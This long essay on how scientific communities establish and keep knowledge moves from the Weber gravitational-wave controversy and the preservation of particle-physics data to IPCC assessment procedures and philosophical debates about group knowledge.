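Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built gravitational wave detectors from aluminum cylinders weighing about a ton and a half. A passing wave should make the cylinders vibrate very slightly. From 1969 he reported that two cylinders, one in Maryland and one near Chicago, responded at the same moment more often than chance would explain. The rate was about 1,000 times what physicists expected from Einstein's theory, and six other experiments detected no waves.

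The six groups might have shown that Weber was wrong, or they might have built poor detectors. A good detector would register strong gravitational waves if they were reaching Earth and nothing if they weren't, but the experiments were meant to establish whether such waves were reaching Earth. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress. Feiten's seminar slides on Collins's argument, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, list other things that scientists told Collins they considered, including the experimenters' personalities, nationalities and universities. Feiten points out that scientists may use such criteria even when scientific ones are available.

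The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that physicists broke the circle with good arguments. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Experiment in Physics*, lists strategies for deciding whether to trust an experiment, such as checking that the apparatus reproduces known effects and ruling out other explanations. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin 2010) applies these strategies to Weber's case. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found the pulses in the data, while Weber's method of analysis could not pick them out. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and still found no sign of gravity waves when they analyzed their own data using Weber's preferred method.

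Weber's analysis also contained mistakes, which the IBM physicist Richard Garwin described in the Physics Today letter *Detection of gravity waves challenged* (1974). A programming error made some events at one detector count as simultaneous with the next event at the other, no matter when that occurred. This error created nearly all the supposed signals in four days of data. Weber had also reported a 2.6-sigma excess of coincidences with a detector in Rochester, New York, without realizing that one clock used local time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the recordings he matched were four hours apart.

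Garwin suspected that Weber's group had selected favorable data too, and reported a test by his colleague James Levine of how much such selection could matter. Levine divided computer-generated random data into 40 segments and tried three thresholds for each of two imaginary detectors. For each segment he kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences. Chance alone should have produced 1,811 coincidences in total, or about 45 per segment, with a typical fluctuation of √45 = 6.7. Choosing the best combination added about 6.5 per segment. Over 40 segments this came to 258 extra coincidences, a six sigma excess, because the typical fluctuation of the total was only √1,811, or about 43.

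Weber replied in the same issue that his group had corrected the programming error and still found about eight events a day on that tape. He added that none of his published results depended entirely on the computer analysis of one series of tapes. In 1976 he published data showing an excess at several thresholds, but by then hardly anyone in the field took his results seriously.

Collins (1985) argues in *Changing Order* that calibration need not have settled the dispute over Weber's gravitational wave claims, because Weber could have denied that an artificial pulse acts on the cylinder as a gravitational wave does. Weber weakened his own case by accepting the test. Collins (1981) argues in *Son of Seven Sexes* that the dispute ended around 1975 because Garwin, and then others, made forthright negative statements about results that were themselves ambiguous. Collins denies having said that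 the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

Collins is right that calibration couldn't force Weber to concede. Unless real signals resemble the test pulse, a detector that registers the pulse may still miss them. But the other mistakes don't depend on what gravitational waves are like. A method that turns random numbers into a six sigma signal is unreliable whether or not such waves exist. Physicists can therefore look for false alarms using data that can't contain a signal, without first agreeing on the right answer. LIGO does this when it shifts one detector's data in time. It also has to add artificial signals to find out whether it would miss a real wave, and Collins's objection still applies to that test in principle.

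This problem usually matters less in practice. Franklin calls the Weber case atypical in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, because in most experiments the calibration signal is clearly suitable, and where it isn't, physicists work hard to check it. The CMS team, for example, checked its electron-based calibration with real photons. In a 2016 chapter they wrote together about their long dispute, Franklin and Collins still disagreed about method and about what the people involved had intended, but no longer about whether social factors play some part in the acceptance of scientific results.

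### Hands-on skill in a large collaboration

Reviewing from internal notes, as ATLAS does, suits data analysis fairly well, because much of an analyst's skill ends up in code that a colleague can run. Work on the detector itself is harder to review. A note can record that someone cleaned a surface or tightened a clamp, but not how carefully they did it, and a reviewer reading the note years later can't observe the work. The OPERA team had recorded the correct delay for its optical fiber, but nobody could tell from that figure that a connector was later loose.

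A collaboration can test a detector even if nobody can describe how the technicians assembled it so well. It can fire lasers at the crystals or check that the detector gives the right mass for the Z boson, but these tests cover only the faults that someone thought to test for. People who can do a job but not explain it can also justify their work by demonstrating it, as Checkhov did, if they are still there and colleagues can come and watch. ATLAS has institutes all over the world, so most members rarely see each other work. Collins thinks video meetings work reasonably well between people who already know each other but can't replace personal contact indefinitely, though he admits that his surveys on this are small.

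He also suggests that scientists report how hard an experiment is. In his made-up example, a team needed about 165 runs to get its first good result and now needs about seven for each new sample. If we assume for simplicity that every run has the same chance of success, a newcomer with a 1 in 7 chance would fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so 20 failures would suggest that something was wrong. With a 1 in 165 chance, 20 straight failures would happen about 89% of the time, and the newcomer should keep trying. A sentence or two in an internal note would be enough to tell newcomers how hard the experiment is.

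Video could preserve more than written instructions, mainly because a camera also records what the experimenter doesn't think worth mentioning. A film of Checkhov at work would have shown the short thread and the lard, but not which mattered more or how the right amount of grease looked to someone with experience. If an attempt to repeat an experiment fails, someone can go back to the film and look for the difference.

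## What is lost when an experiment ends

After a collider experiment stops taking data, its members usually retire or join other projects, and the files they leave behind are hard for anyone else to use. Checkhov, by contrast, was still working on the same problem, so he could fly back to Glasgow with a better piece of sapphire.

A stored collision is a list of detector signals. To get a physical quantity from it, an analyst needs software, calibrations, simulated events and a record of how many collisions the accelerator delivered. For example:

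cross-section = events observed ÷ (efficiency × integrated luminosity)

Integrated luminosity measures how many chances the beams had to produce a process. For example, if an analyst had 1,000 events, an efficiency of 50% and an integrated luminosity of 100 inverse picobarns, the cross-section would be 1,000/(0.5 × 100) = 20 picobarns. If the luminosity file were lost, the analyst would still have the 1,000 events but couldn't calculate the cross-section.

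*Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Basaglia, Bellis and colleagues, 2023) counts as data everything people created in planning, running and using an experiment, including software, logbooks, minutes of meetings and even address books.

### Four levels of preservation

Basaglia and colleagues wrote for DPHEP, an international group that particle physicists formed at the end of 2008, when several large colliders had closed or were about to. *Status Report of the DPHEP Study Group* (Akopov, Amerio and colleagues, 2012) describes in detail the four levels of preservation that the group defined.

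| Level | What the collaboration keeps | What a later user can do | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra documentation, such as internal notes and technical drawings | Look up how a published result came about | Cheap if planned from the start; allows no new analysis |
| 2 | Data in a simplified format, such as each particle's energy and momentum | Teaching and simple exercises | Experts must choose the contents; upkeep is modest |
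| 3 | Analysis software and the data it reads | Full analyses, if the existing reconstruction and simulated events suit the question | Someone must keep the software working |
| 4 | Reconstruction and simulation software with the basic data | Simulate new processes, derive new corrections and study all the errors | Significant resources to set up and maintain |

*Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (2011) reports that level 1 often takes substantial work and that level 2 is too shallow for detailed studies of systematic uncertainty. The group first thought of each level as including the ones below it, but *Data Preservation and Long Term Analysis in High Energy Physics* (2012) treats them as complementary. Specialists are still needed even at level 4. Akopov and colleagues warn against redoing the official calibrations or retuning the simulation without high-level experts.

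An experiment needs an estimated two or three extra full-time specialists to set up a preservation system, and each laboratory then needs an archivist for at least half their time. Basaglia and colleagues estimate that preservation costs in total no more than a few thousandths of what the experiments cost, and they attribute about 10% of the experiments' publications to dedicated preservation projects. Volunteers do most of the long-term work, so the true cost is probably higher.

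Some collaborations don't have the resources for level 4 preservation. MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, announced the release of its data and analysis software in October 2025 but chose not to preserve the system that simulates and processes events, because adapting it to newer computers would have taken more effort than the collaboration could provide. Outsiders can change the weights of the existing simulated events, but they can't produce new ones.

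### Rescuing JADE

JADE recorded collisions between electrons and positrons at DESY, a laboratory in Hamburg, from 1979 to 1986. It had only 50 to 70 members at a time. Two of them, Bethke and Wagner, tell its story in *The JADE Experiment at the PETRA e⁺e⁻ collider* (2022).

The collaboration finished its analyses around 1991 and had no plan for the data, about one terabyte on some 6,500 tapes. DESY's computer center routinely deleted files that nobody used, and most of the simulated events were gone by 1990. The center later moved the remaining tapes into storage to make room for a new collider, then needed the storage space too. In 1996 DESY decided to retire the mainframe that read the tapes.

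Jan Olsson, a JADE member at DESY, organized a rescue of the experiment's files. To save memory, JADE's programmers had assigned meanings to single bits and bytes, so a computer that ordered its bytes differently would misread the files. To convert them, the rescuers needed the source code of an old data-management program. Someone had marked it "holy", which should have protected it from deletion, but DESY no longer had it. They eventually found a copy, but it no longer compiled.

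By the summer of 1997 they had solved these problems and copied the data onto 600 cartridges, with a second set in a member's office. They left out the raw data. An earlier account, Bethke (2010), in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, includes the raw data in the move, but 600 cartridges of 800 megabytes hold only 480 gigabytes, enough for the 420 gigabytes of processed data but not for the 600 gigabytes of raw data as well.

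The luminosity files had also vanished. A worldwide search among members found nothing until Olsson discovered a printout on green recycled paper, too faint to scan. Someone typed in the numbers, and an error-checking routine in the old software caught five mistakes. Nobody ever found the program that simulated the muon detector.

Olsson and Pedro Movilla Fernandez, a student in Aachen, had the rest of the software working again by 1999. Physicists used it to study the strong coupling, which measures the strength of the force between quarks. Theory predicts that the coupling weakens as energy rises, and the effect is larger at JADE's energies than at those of later colliders. While JADE was running, physicists hardly used its lowest-energy data because their simulations of collisions didn't match the data well. Simulations developed in the 1990s did, but physicists could only show this by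 passing the simulated particles through the revived model of the detector.

In JADE's time, the best value of the strong coupling at 35 GeV was 0.14 ± 0.02. The new analysis gave 0.117 ± 0.005 at 91 GeV, which is nearly three times as precise after allowing for the difference in energy. JADE's data alone now rule out a constant coupling at 99% confidence. The revival had produced three doctoral theses and ten journal articles by 2013.

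Akopov and colleagues attribute this success to huge individual commitment and some luck. In 2010 Bethke wrote that only experts in Munich and Hamburg knew enough to analyze the data. JADE's members voted unanimously in 2022 to make everything public, and the release followed in 2026.

### New analyses of old data

LEP, the collider that preceded the LHC in the same tunnel, ran from 1989 to 2000. About ten years after it closed, physicists used revived software from ALEPH, one of its four experiments, to look for Higgs bosons that decay into four tau leptons, a search the collaboration had not done during its lifetime. They had to simulate this decay from scratch, so simplified data would not have been enough.

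Two more recent examples appear in Bellis, Boyd and colleagues (2026), *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, DPHEP's latest report. One team used machine learning to identify jets from bottom quarks in ALEPH's 1994 data, and rejected up to ten times as much background as ALEPH's own methods had at the same efficiency. Graham Wilson of the University of Kansas can run all the software of another LEP experiment, OPAL, on a laptop, and quickly reproduced a result from 2000. He is now trying to improve on it, aiming for a systematic uncertainty of 1%. While checking the simulation, he found that electrons leave clusters of signals about 3% smaller in the real detector than in the simulated one. He suspects that the old simulation puts too much material in front of the calorimeter, but he no longer has the original specialists at hand to ask.

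Some LEP files have disappeared or become corrupted. DELPHI, a third LEP experiment, lost the original raw data of the first pair of W bosons recorded at any electron–positron collider, though members found a copy inside another file. Few people still know DELPHI's programming tools, so a project is converting the data to a modern format. CERN keeps all its copies of LEP data in one building, so Czech physicists have copied DELPHI's 32 terabytes of public data to their own servers.

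Good documents can sometimes make up for missing people. Andrew Chisholm of the University of Birmingham describes an attempt to analyze film from a CERN bubble chamber that operated from 1965 to 1976, without help from the original team. The chamber's handbook gave the strength of the magnetic field and the positions of reference marks on the windows. From about 300 exposures, Chisholm and his colleagues reconstructed 50 candidate decays and obtained a kaon mass close to the known value. This is encouraging, but a bubble chamber is far simpler than ATLAS, and they could check their understanding of the chamber against the known mass.

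### Open data and stored software

CERN's policy requires experiments to release substantial amounts of data within five years of collecting them. In early 2026, CERN's Open Data portal held over 5 petabytes in 3 million files from eight experiments, and JADE has since become the ninth. That is only about 0.25% of the two exabytes of LHC data in storage, though public versions are often much more compact. ALICE, an LHC experiment that studies collisions of heavy nuclei, shrank one dataset from 1.2 petabytes to 52 terabytes while keeping it generally useful for analysis.

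CMS releases half of each year's data after six years and the rest after ten. It has released everything from the LHC's first run, but by July 2026 it was still preparing the first half of its 2017 data. LHCb, which specializes in particles containing bottom and charm quarks, introduced a different system in February 2026. Users request the events and quantities they want through a web page, without learning the experiment's software. About 20 requests had arrived by the time of DPHEP's report.

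ATLAS keeps all its raw data but no longer actively supports processing the data from its first run, which include the collisions behind its Higgs discovery. It will also drop this support for the second and third runs once the upgraded LHC is operating, because recalibrating reprocessed data takes immense effort. Physicists will still be able to analyze the final, calibrated data from those two runs and simulate new events for them, using containers that package a program with the old software it depends on.

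Security rules can block old programs even when they are stored in containers, and somebody still has to provide computers to run them. Arbey, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, reject the idea of simply freezing a system. H1, an experiment that ran at DESY until 2007, instead moves its software to a new operating system every few years. Collaborations can also store an analysis as a workflow that a computer can rerun from start to finish. ALICE records the software version, settings and input data of every centrally run analysis. Few ATLAS teams use the tools for storing workflows, although members hope that AI agents will make this easier by rebuilding analyses from published papers.

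Guidance is also becoming more formal, as in *Recommendations for Best Practices for Data Preservation and Open Science in HEP* (Campana, Chakaberia and colleagues, 2025). But Arbey and colleagues conclude that the heritage of complex particle physics experiments is "in general lost", and estimate that only a few percent of experiments are active in preservation. They based that estimate on how many take part in DPHEP, so it may miss preservation work done outside it.

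### Searching the internal notes

H1's archive contains more than 12,000 digital notes and documents and about 4,000 internal presentations. The collaboration is developing ChatH1, a tool that finds relevant passages in H1's documents and code and uses a language model to answer questions based on them. Brookhaven National Laboratory is also combining AI assistants with document management to retain knowledge.

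Such tools could save a newcomer weeks of searching, but they can't find tacit knowledge that nobody wrote down. They may also return material from internal notes that includes untested hypotheses and technical ideas the collaboration later abandoned. In 2012, years before language models were used to search these archives, Akopov and colleagues recommended marking such material. Without those marks, a tool could present an abandoned correction as the official one, and a user who never met the people involved might not notice.

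### Why physicists leave analyses undocumented

For *Designing for Reproducibility* (2019), Feger, Dallmeier-Tiessen and colleagues interviewed 12 physicists about preserving their work: eight from CMS, three from LHCb and one from ATLAS. The physicists ranged from doctoral students to conveners. The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average and included a demonstration of a CERN service in which analysts describe and store their data, code and workflow.

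The main obstacle was that documentation takes a lot of time and brings little immediate reward. One convener called the prospect of extra citations "a mild incentive" and said starting a new analysis was more motivating. The same convener expected perhaps 5% of researchers to preserve their work after finishing it. Another thought people would fill in compulsory forms carelessly.

Interviewees mostly got information by asking colleagues, and nine of the 12 stressed the importance of knowing the right person. One said that people sometimes remember a crucial slide from a meeting two years earlier that never made it into an article. Many researchers stay for only a few years, and an unfinished analysis can stall for years if the one person who understood it leaves. A convener called such cases "orphan analyses" and expected them to become more common as data volumes grow and contracts stay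 short.

The physicists were more interested in preservation if it helped them while they were still working. They wanted warnings when an input changed, protection against others deleting data they were using, and automatic reruns. One wanted to compare the lists of simulated backgrounds used in different analyses, because leaving one out can produce a false sign of a discovery.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these views are. The researchers also demonstrated their own laboratory's prototype partway through each interview, which may have influenced the later answers. But the low use of similar tools at ATLAS in 2026 suggests that motivation is a real problem.

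### When nobody can explain a part

After a result's authors retire, there may be nobody left who can answer a new objection to one of its steps, even if the result is sound. A result whose parts were each understood by someone can therefore lose that understanding while it remains published and accepted, and readers can't tell this from the paper.

Knowledge of a result can disappear quickly after an experiment ends. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a result has 100 parts, three people understand each one, and each person has a 50% chance of still being reachable after ten years. The chance that none of the three is reachable for any one part is 0.5³, or one in eight, so about 12 parts will have nobody left to explain them. The chance that every part still has someone is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about two in a million. With ten people per part, it rises to 91%. This calculation assumes that people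 leave independently, which is not true in practice, because people who built something together often retire at about the same time.

BABAR, the California experiment on B mesons, is in the middle of this process. It stopped taking data in 2008, and its host laboratory ended support in 2021. Analyses now run at the University of Victoria in Canada, mostly on hardware that is 10 to 20 years old and has begun to fail. Older members are retiring, and younger ones move to other experiments and lose touch. In May 2026 BABAR's council voted unanimously to find a way to preserve everything and make it public. The data, software and documents are already digital, but outsiders would also need a large computing system that can run the old software, and the collaboration knows of none open to them.

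Losing the knowledge behind an old result matters most when current work depends on that result. CMS's photon calibration, for example, relies on a value for the Z boson's mass that comes mainly from LEP. Several LEP experiments measured the mass and agreed, so there is little reason to doubt the value.

CDF's outlying W boson mass is a harder case because a reanalysis might explain it. Fermilab and a site in Italy have stored the data, but in 2023 Basaglia and colleagues reported that there were no plans to maintain the facility for analyzing them. Anyone who attempts a reanalysis may first have to get the software running again, as Olsson did for JADE, and each year there will be fewer former members to ask for help.

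## How the IPCC assesses more research than anyone can read

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body of 195 governments, founded in 1988. It recruits scientists to assess published research on climate change and agree on how far to trust it, and runs no experiments of its own. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts, and ways to limit warming. Each round of reports takes about seven years.

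The sixth round cited some 60,000 references, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop paper that the IPCC has not formally endorsed. Chavelli, in *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6*, counted 13,487 different references in the 2021 physical science report alone. Someone reading ten papers every working day would need about six years to finish them, and the climate literature doubles every five to six years.

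### From outline to approved summary

A report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline for governments to agree on. Some governments use this stage to keep subjects out of the report. *Governmental Approval* mentions opposition to terms such as "fossil fuel," partly from oil-producing countries that wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors, typically five or six for every place, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose among them. Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), each team should include a range of scientific views, both newcomers and experienced members, and people from developing and developed countries.

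A chapter usually has 10 to 20 authors. They write a rough version for internal comment, then a first draft, which outside experts normally have eight weeks to review. The second draft goes to experts and governments at the same time, along with the first draft of a summary for policymakers. Authors must answer every comment by accepting it or giving a reason for rejecting it. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers, whereas ATLAS keeps its internal analysis notes private.

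Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who cannot be authors or reviewers of that chapter. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment, and advise on controversial points. The authors remain responsible for the text, and must record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

Finally, government delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors, and almost always reach consensus. They accept the chapters only as a whole, and the cover must carry a notice that nobody has approved them in detail. Apart from minor editing, the authors can then change the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary, so negotiations over the summary can affect the chapters too. *Politics of Approval* describes the approval session as where the political struggle within the IPCC is most visible.

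Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to dismiss the findings later, but it also lets a determined government weaken a sentence. Readers can look for such changes by comparing the approved summary with the drafts and the chapters.

The 2021 report had 234 official authors. According to the IPCC, 36 were review editors, which leaves 198 responsible for the text. The IPCC also counts 1,891 expert reviewers and 47 governments that took part in the review. They sent 23,462 comments on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in a last round, 78,007 in all. That is about 390 comments for each of the 198 authors and, if the review editors divided the comments equally, more than 2,100 for each editor. The editors could notice that a comment had no answer, but could hardly check whether every answer was right.

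### Confidence and likelihood

Authors use a fixed vocabulary, called calibrated language, to express how sure they are. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement within it as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Several independent lines of good evidence justify high confidence when they agree, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level.

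If the authors can also estimate a probability, they use a likelihood term. The IPCC's 2010 guidance note for authors defines the main terms as follows.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

If a report calls 100 statements likely, up to about a third of them could turn out to be false even if the authors judged well. Particle physicists' five-sigma threshold is far stricter, but governments planning sea defenses can't wait for that much certainty.

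### Where the range for climate sensitivity comes from

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range a panel of American scientists gave in 1979. It offered no best estimate because the lines of evidence disagreed. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with high confidence, and gave a best estimate of 3 °C. The summary refers readers to chapter 7 of the report, which assesses four lines of evidence.

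One line of evidence adds up the physical processes. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.93 watts of extra heat per square meter. For each degree of warming, the Earth would radiate 3.22 more watts per square meter to space if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapor, ice and snow shrink, and clouds change. Together these effects cancel about 2.06 of the 3.22 watts, which leaves 1.16. The Earth therefore has to warm by 3.93/1.16, or about 3.4 °C, to radiate the extra heat to space.

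The chapter's likely range for the 1.16 is 0.38 either way, from 0.78 to 1.54 watts per degree. The warming is 5.0 °C at 0.78 and 2.6 °C at 1.54. The same error moves the upper end of the warming range much further than the lower end, which is why scientists have found it so hard to rule out high sensitivities.

A second line of evidence uses the warming measured so far. Between the late nineteenth century and 2006–2019, the surface warmed by about 1.03 °C. Human and natural influences had added about 2.20 watts per square meter, of which 0.59 was still going into heating the oceans and the rest of the planet. The remaining 1.61 watts had produced 1.03 °C of warming, so in proportion 3.93 watts would produce 2.5 °C. This figure is probably too low, because parts of the Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed slowly so far, and the planet will shed heat less effectively as they catch up.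 Allowing for this raises the estimate to about 3.5 °C. In 2013 scientists understood this effect less well, and low estimates from the historical record had helped lower the bottom of the range to 1.5 °C.

The third line of evidence comes from past climates. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the world was about 5 to 7 °C cooler than before industrialization. If sensitivity were very high, the lower carbon dioxide and larger ice sheets of that time should have made it colder still. Ancient warm periods are evidence against very low values. For the fourth line, researchers look for a measurable quantity, such as a feature of cloud behavior, that varies with sensitivity across many climate models, and then check its real value. The authors did not treat the sensitivities of the latest models, which ran from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, as evidence in their own right.

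None of these four lines of evidence would justify the 2021 range alone. Combining them narrows the range, but by less if they share errors, as with measurements of the W boson's mass. The four lines share some inputs, including the heat trapped by doubled carbon dioxide, and scientists use climate models to interpret several of them. Scientists therefore have to judge how much error the lines have in common when deciding how far to narrow the range.

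Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, had made that judgment explicit in a statistical calculation. They found a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, close to the one the IPCC adopted a year later. But at least four of the paper's 25 authors also helped write chapter 7, including one of the two who coordinated it. People who have worked on a problem are best able to assess the research on it, and they take less of what they cite on trust than an outsider would. But the overlap also means that the agreement between the two ranges is not an independent check.

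### Glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. This was wrong, since many of the glaciers are hundreds of meters thick. The IPCC had cited a report by the conservation group WWF, which took the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. In a 2010 letter to *Science*, the glaciologist Graham Cogley and colleagues suggested that the date may also have come partly from an older scientific estimate for the year 2350.

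Hardwig pointed out that a chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has the evidence, but this one didn't. Reviewers had questioned the passage in draft, but the authors did not follow up their comments properly. The date was in a chapter about Asia, and the glacier specialists who could have spotted the mistake were mostly working on the physical science report. The date did not appear in the summary for policymakers. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010.

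The IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review its procedures. In its August 2010 report, the council judged the assessment process successful overall but recommended many changes, including stronger oversight by review editors and a policy on conflicts of interest. It also found that the summary on impacts expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. Hicks and Ward write that the IPCC made several improvements as a result.

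Under the current rules, authors must check the quality of every source, and newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. The working groups should also cross-check topics they share. The IPCC has had a procedure for reporting errors since 2011. If the original authors deny a mistake and an initial review doesn't settle the matter, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who worked on neither that assessment nor the current one. The procedure covers only errors the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time.

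These rules would probably have kept the 2035 date out of the IPCC report if people had followed them. They are less effective against a plausible mistake in a peer-reviewed paper, which a chapter team may have no reason to question.

### Outcomes that consensus can hide

A group that has to agree may leave out whatever it can't agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. The range left out possible rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought scientists didn't understand them well enough to estimate them. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that readers could take such numbers for the full range of possibilities. They wanted assessments to give less certain but more dangerous outcomes as much attention as the points everyone accepted.

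The 2007 summary stated the omission and did not call 59 centimeters an upper limit, but people often repeat a number without its caveat. The 2021 report handled the problem better. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100 and added that a rise approaching 2 meters could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. This higher figure carried low confidence and no probability, so an engineer designing a barrier now knows about the danger but still has to decide how much weight to give it.

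### What readers take the words to mean

Readers don't always understand likelihood terms as the IPCC defines them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities such statements conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70%, for example, expects 30 in 100 such statements to be wrong, when the IPCC means at most 10.

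The answers came closer to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared beside the word, and this held across 17 languages. Because adding the numbers helped, at least part of the problem is the wording, though some low answers may have come from people who understood the word but doubted the claim. The 2021 summary for policymakers mostly left the numbers in a footnote, although printing "very likely (90–100%)" in the text takes little extra space.

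### The seventh assessment

The IPCC has chosen 664 authors and review editors for the main reports of its seventh assessment, and the three working groups held their first joint meeting of authors in Paris in December 2025. By early December 2026, governments still hadn't agreed on when the reports should appear.

The dispute is about whether all three reports should be ready for the global stocktake, which ends in late 2028 and reviews progress under the Paris climate agreement. Many countries want them to be. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal of those who want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later, according to Carbon Brief. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four schedules that delegates considered in October, the fastest finishing in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. Opponents of a 2028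 deadline say that it would leave the authors less than three years and politicize the science.

That October meeting, in Addis Ababa, was the sixth in a row to end without a timeline. On December 4 governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 but put off the timeline until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The article quotes the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, calling the budget a "severe compromise." Skea had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Because the IPCC works by consensus, a few governments can hold up the work of hundreds of scientists, whereas a collider collaboration can outvote a few unhappy institutes.

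### Using AI to sift the literature

If authors cite the same number of papers in each seven-year round while the literature doubles every five to six years, the share they cite falls by more than half each time. The IPCC's workshop paper describes several ways AI could help, such as filtering 50,000 or more records for relevance, finding related papers in other languages and sorting review comments by topic.

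The first rules apply to a special report on climate change and cities, which will be the first product of the seventh assessment. The leaders of the working groups wrote a guidance note for its authors. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organizing data if they document and verify the results. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. A seven-page table classifies particular uses as permitted, cautionary or prohibited. Each chapter team must declare how it used AI, and support staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism.

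In February 2026, 41 people, including AI experts from outside climate science, met in Reading, England, to discuss methods of assessment. They reached the "firm conclusion" that the IPCC needs some kind of standing group to follow developments in AI and write guidance on its use and misuse (IPCC, 2026).

The workshop paper also claims that AI cannot judge the quality of a study or assign levels of confidence, and that gradual improvement won't remove such limits. It cites research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident. These findings are a good reason to check the models people have tested, but they can't show what later models will be able to do. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* gives a reason for caution that depends less on the models' abilities. The IPCC exists partly to give governments shared facts, so its choices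 about AI are political and social as well as technical, and a government that distrusts the software may reject a sound conclusion.

A program's mistakes in sifting papers are hard to see, even though sifting looks like its safest use. Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 papers are relevant, and the program finds 95% of them but wrongly keeps 5% of the others. The authors then have 4,750 + 2,250 = 7,000 papers to look at, and they never see 250 relevant ones. To check the program, they could read a random sample of the 43,000 rejected papers. A sample of 500 would contain about three relevant papers on average, which would suggest that the program misses few papers but would not show which kinds it misses.

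The missing papers matter more if they have something in common. The workshop paper warns that AI tools may favor research in English and from richer countries. The existing method already does this. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* estimates that only 11 of the roughly 13,500 references in the 2021 physical science report were in a language other than English. A program trained on the papers that earlier authors chose would probably learn the same preference, while one designed to search in many languages could reduce it. The authors could check for this preference by testing the program separately on papers in each language, using specialists who can read them.

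## Can a group know what none of its members knows?

A relevant paper that no IPCC author reads is still available in a journal. Some philosophers hold that scientists as a community know what such a paper reports, even if every one of them has forgotten it. This would be group knowledge, which belongs to a collaboration or community itself and not only to its members. Hardwig raised this possibility with his chain of five people but left it open.

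Hardly anyone disputes that groups produce knowledge that no individual could, but people disagree about who has that knowledge afterwards. Once ATLAS and CMS had published the mass of the Higgs boson, any member could read the number and believe it for good reasons. If people can know things on other people's evidence, thousands of members know the mass, and the collaborations know nothing here that their members don't. A clear case of a group knowing more than its members would require a truth that the group knows but no member does, even at second hand.

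One sentence is enough to learn that the Higgs boson's mass is about 125 GeV, but not to understand how physicists established it. A group might therefore know things that none of its members understands.

### When enough members know

On the summative view, a group knows something only if enough of its members know it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that ascribing mental states to a group is "always an indirect way" of ascribing them to its members. The view is attractive mainly because it makes sense of most everyday talk about what governments and committees know without assuming any minds beyond those of the people involved.

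Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, works through some repairs that the simple version needs. A government can know something because a few ministers do, even if most civil servants don't, so only the knowledge of members with authority to decide counts. They must also have it in their role as members. Suppose the same seven students make up a university's library committee and its squash club, and all seven know that the library is short of textbooks. The committee knows this, but it would be odd to say that the squash club does.

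Members can also know something that their group doesn't. LSE's *Who Knows?* describes a jury whose members all have reliable evidence that the defendant is guilty, even though the jury, following its proper standards, does not. Similarly, physicists can be privately sure of a signal before it reaches the five sigma their collaboration requires to claim it. A summativist can deal with such cases by requiring members to know the fact by the group's standards.

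Such repairs can't help if a group knows something that no member knows at all. Kallestrup thinks this happens, but always depends on facts about the members, including how they work together. Other philosophers say it can also depend on documents and machines.

### Experiments and telescopes

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Knorr Cetina claims that in high-energy physics the experiment replaces the individual as the knower, while in molecular biology individuals keep that role. Her claim about physics makes sense if a knower must have the whole justification for a result. No physicist has the whole justification for the measured value of the Higgs mass, but the experiment, with its people, detector, software and records, comes close.

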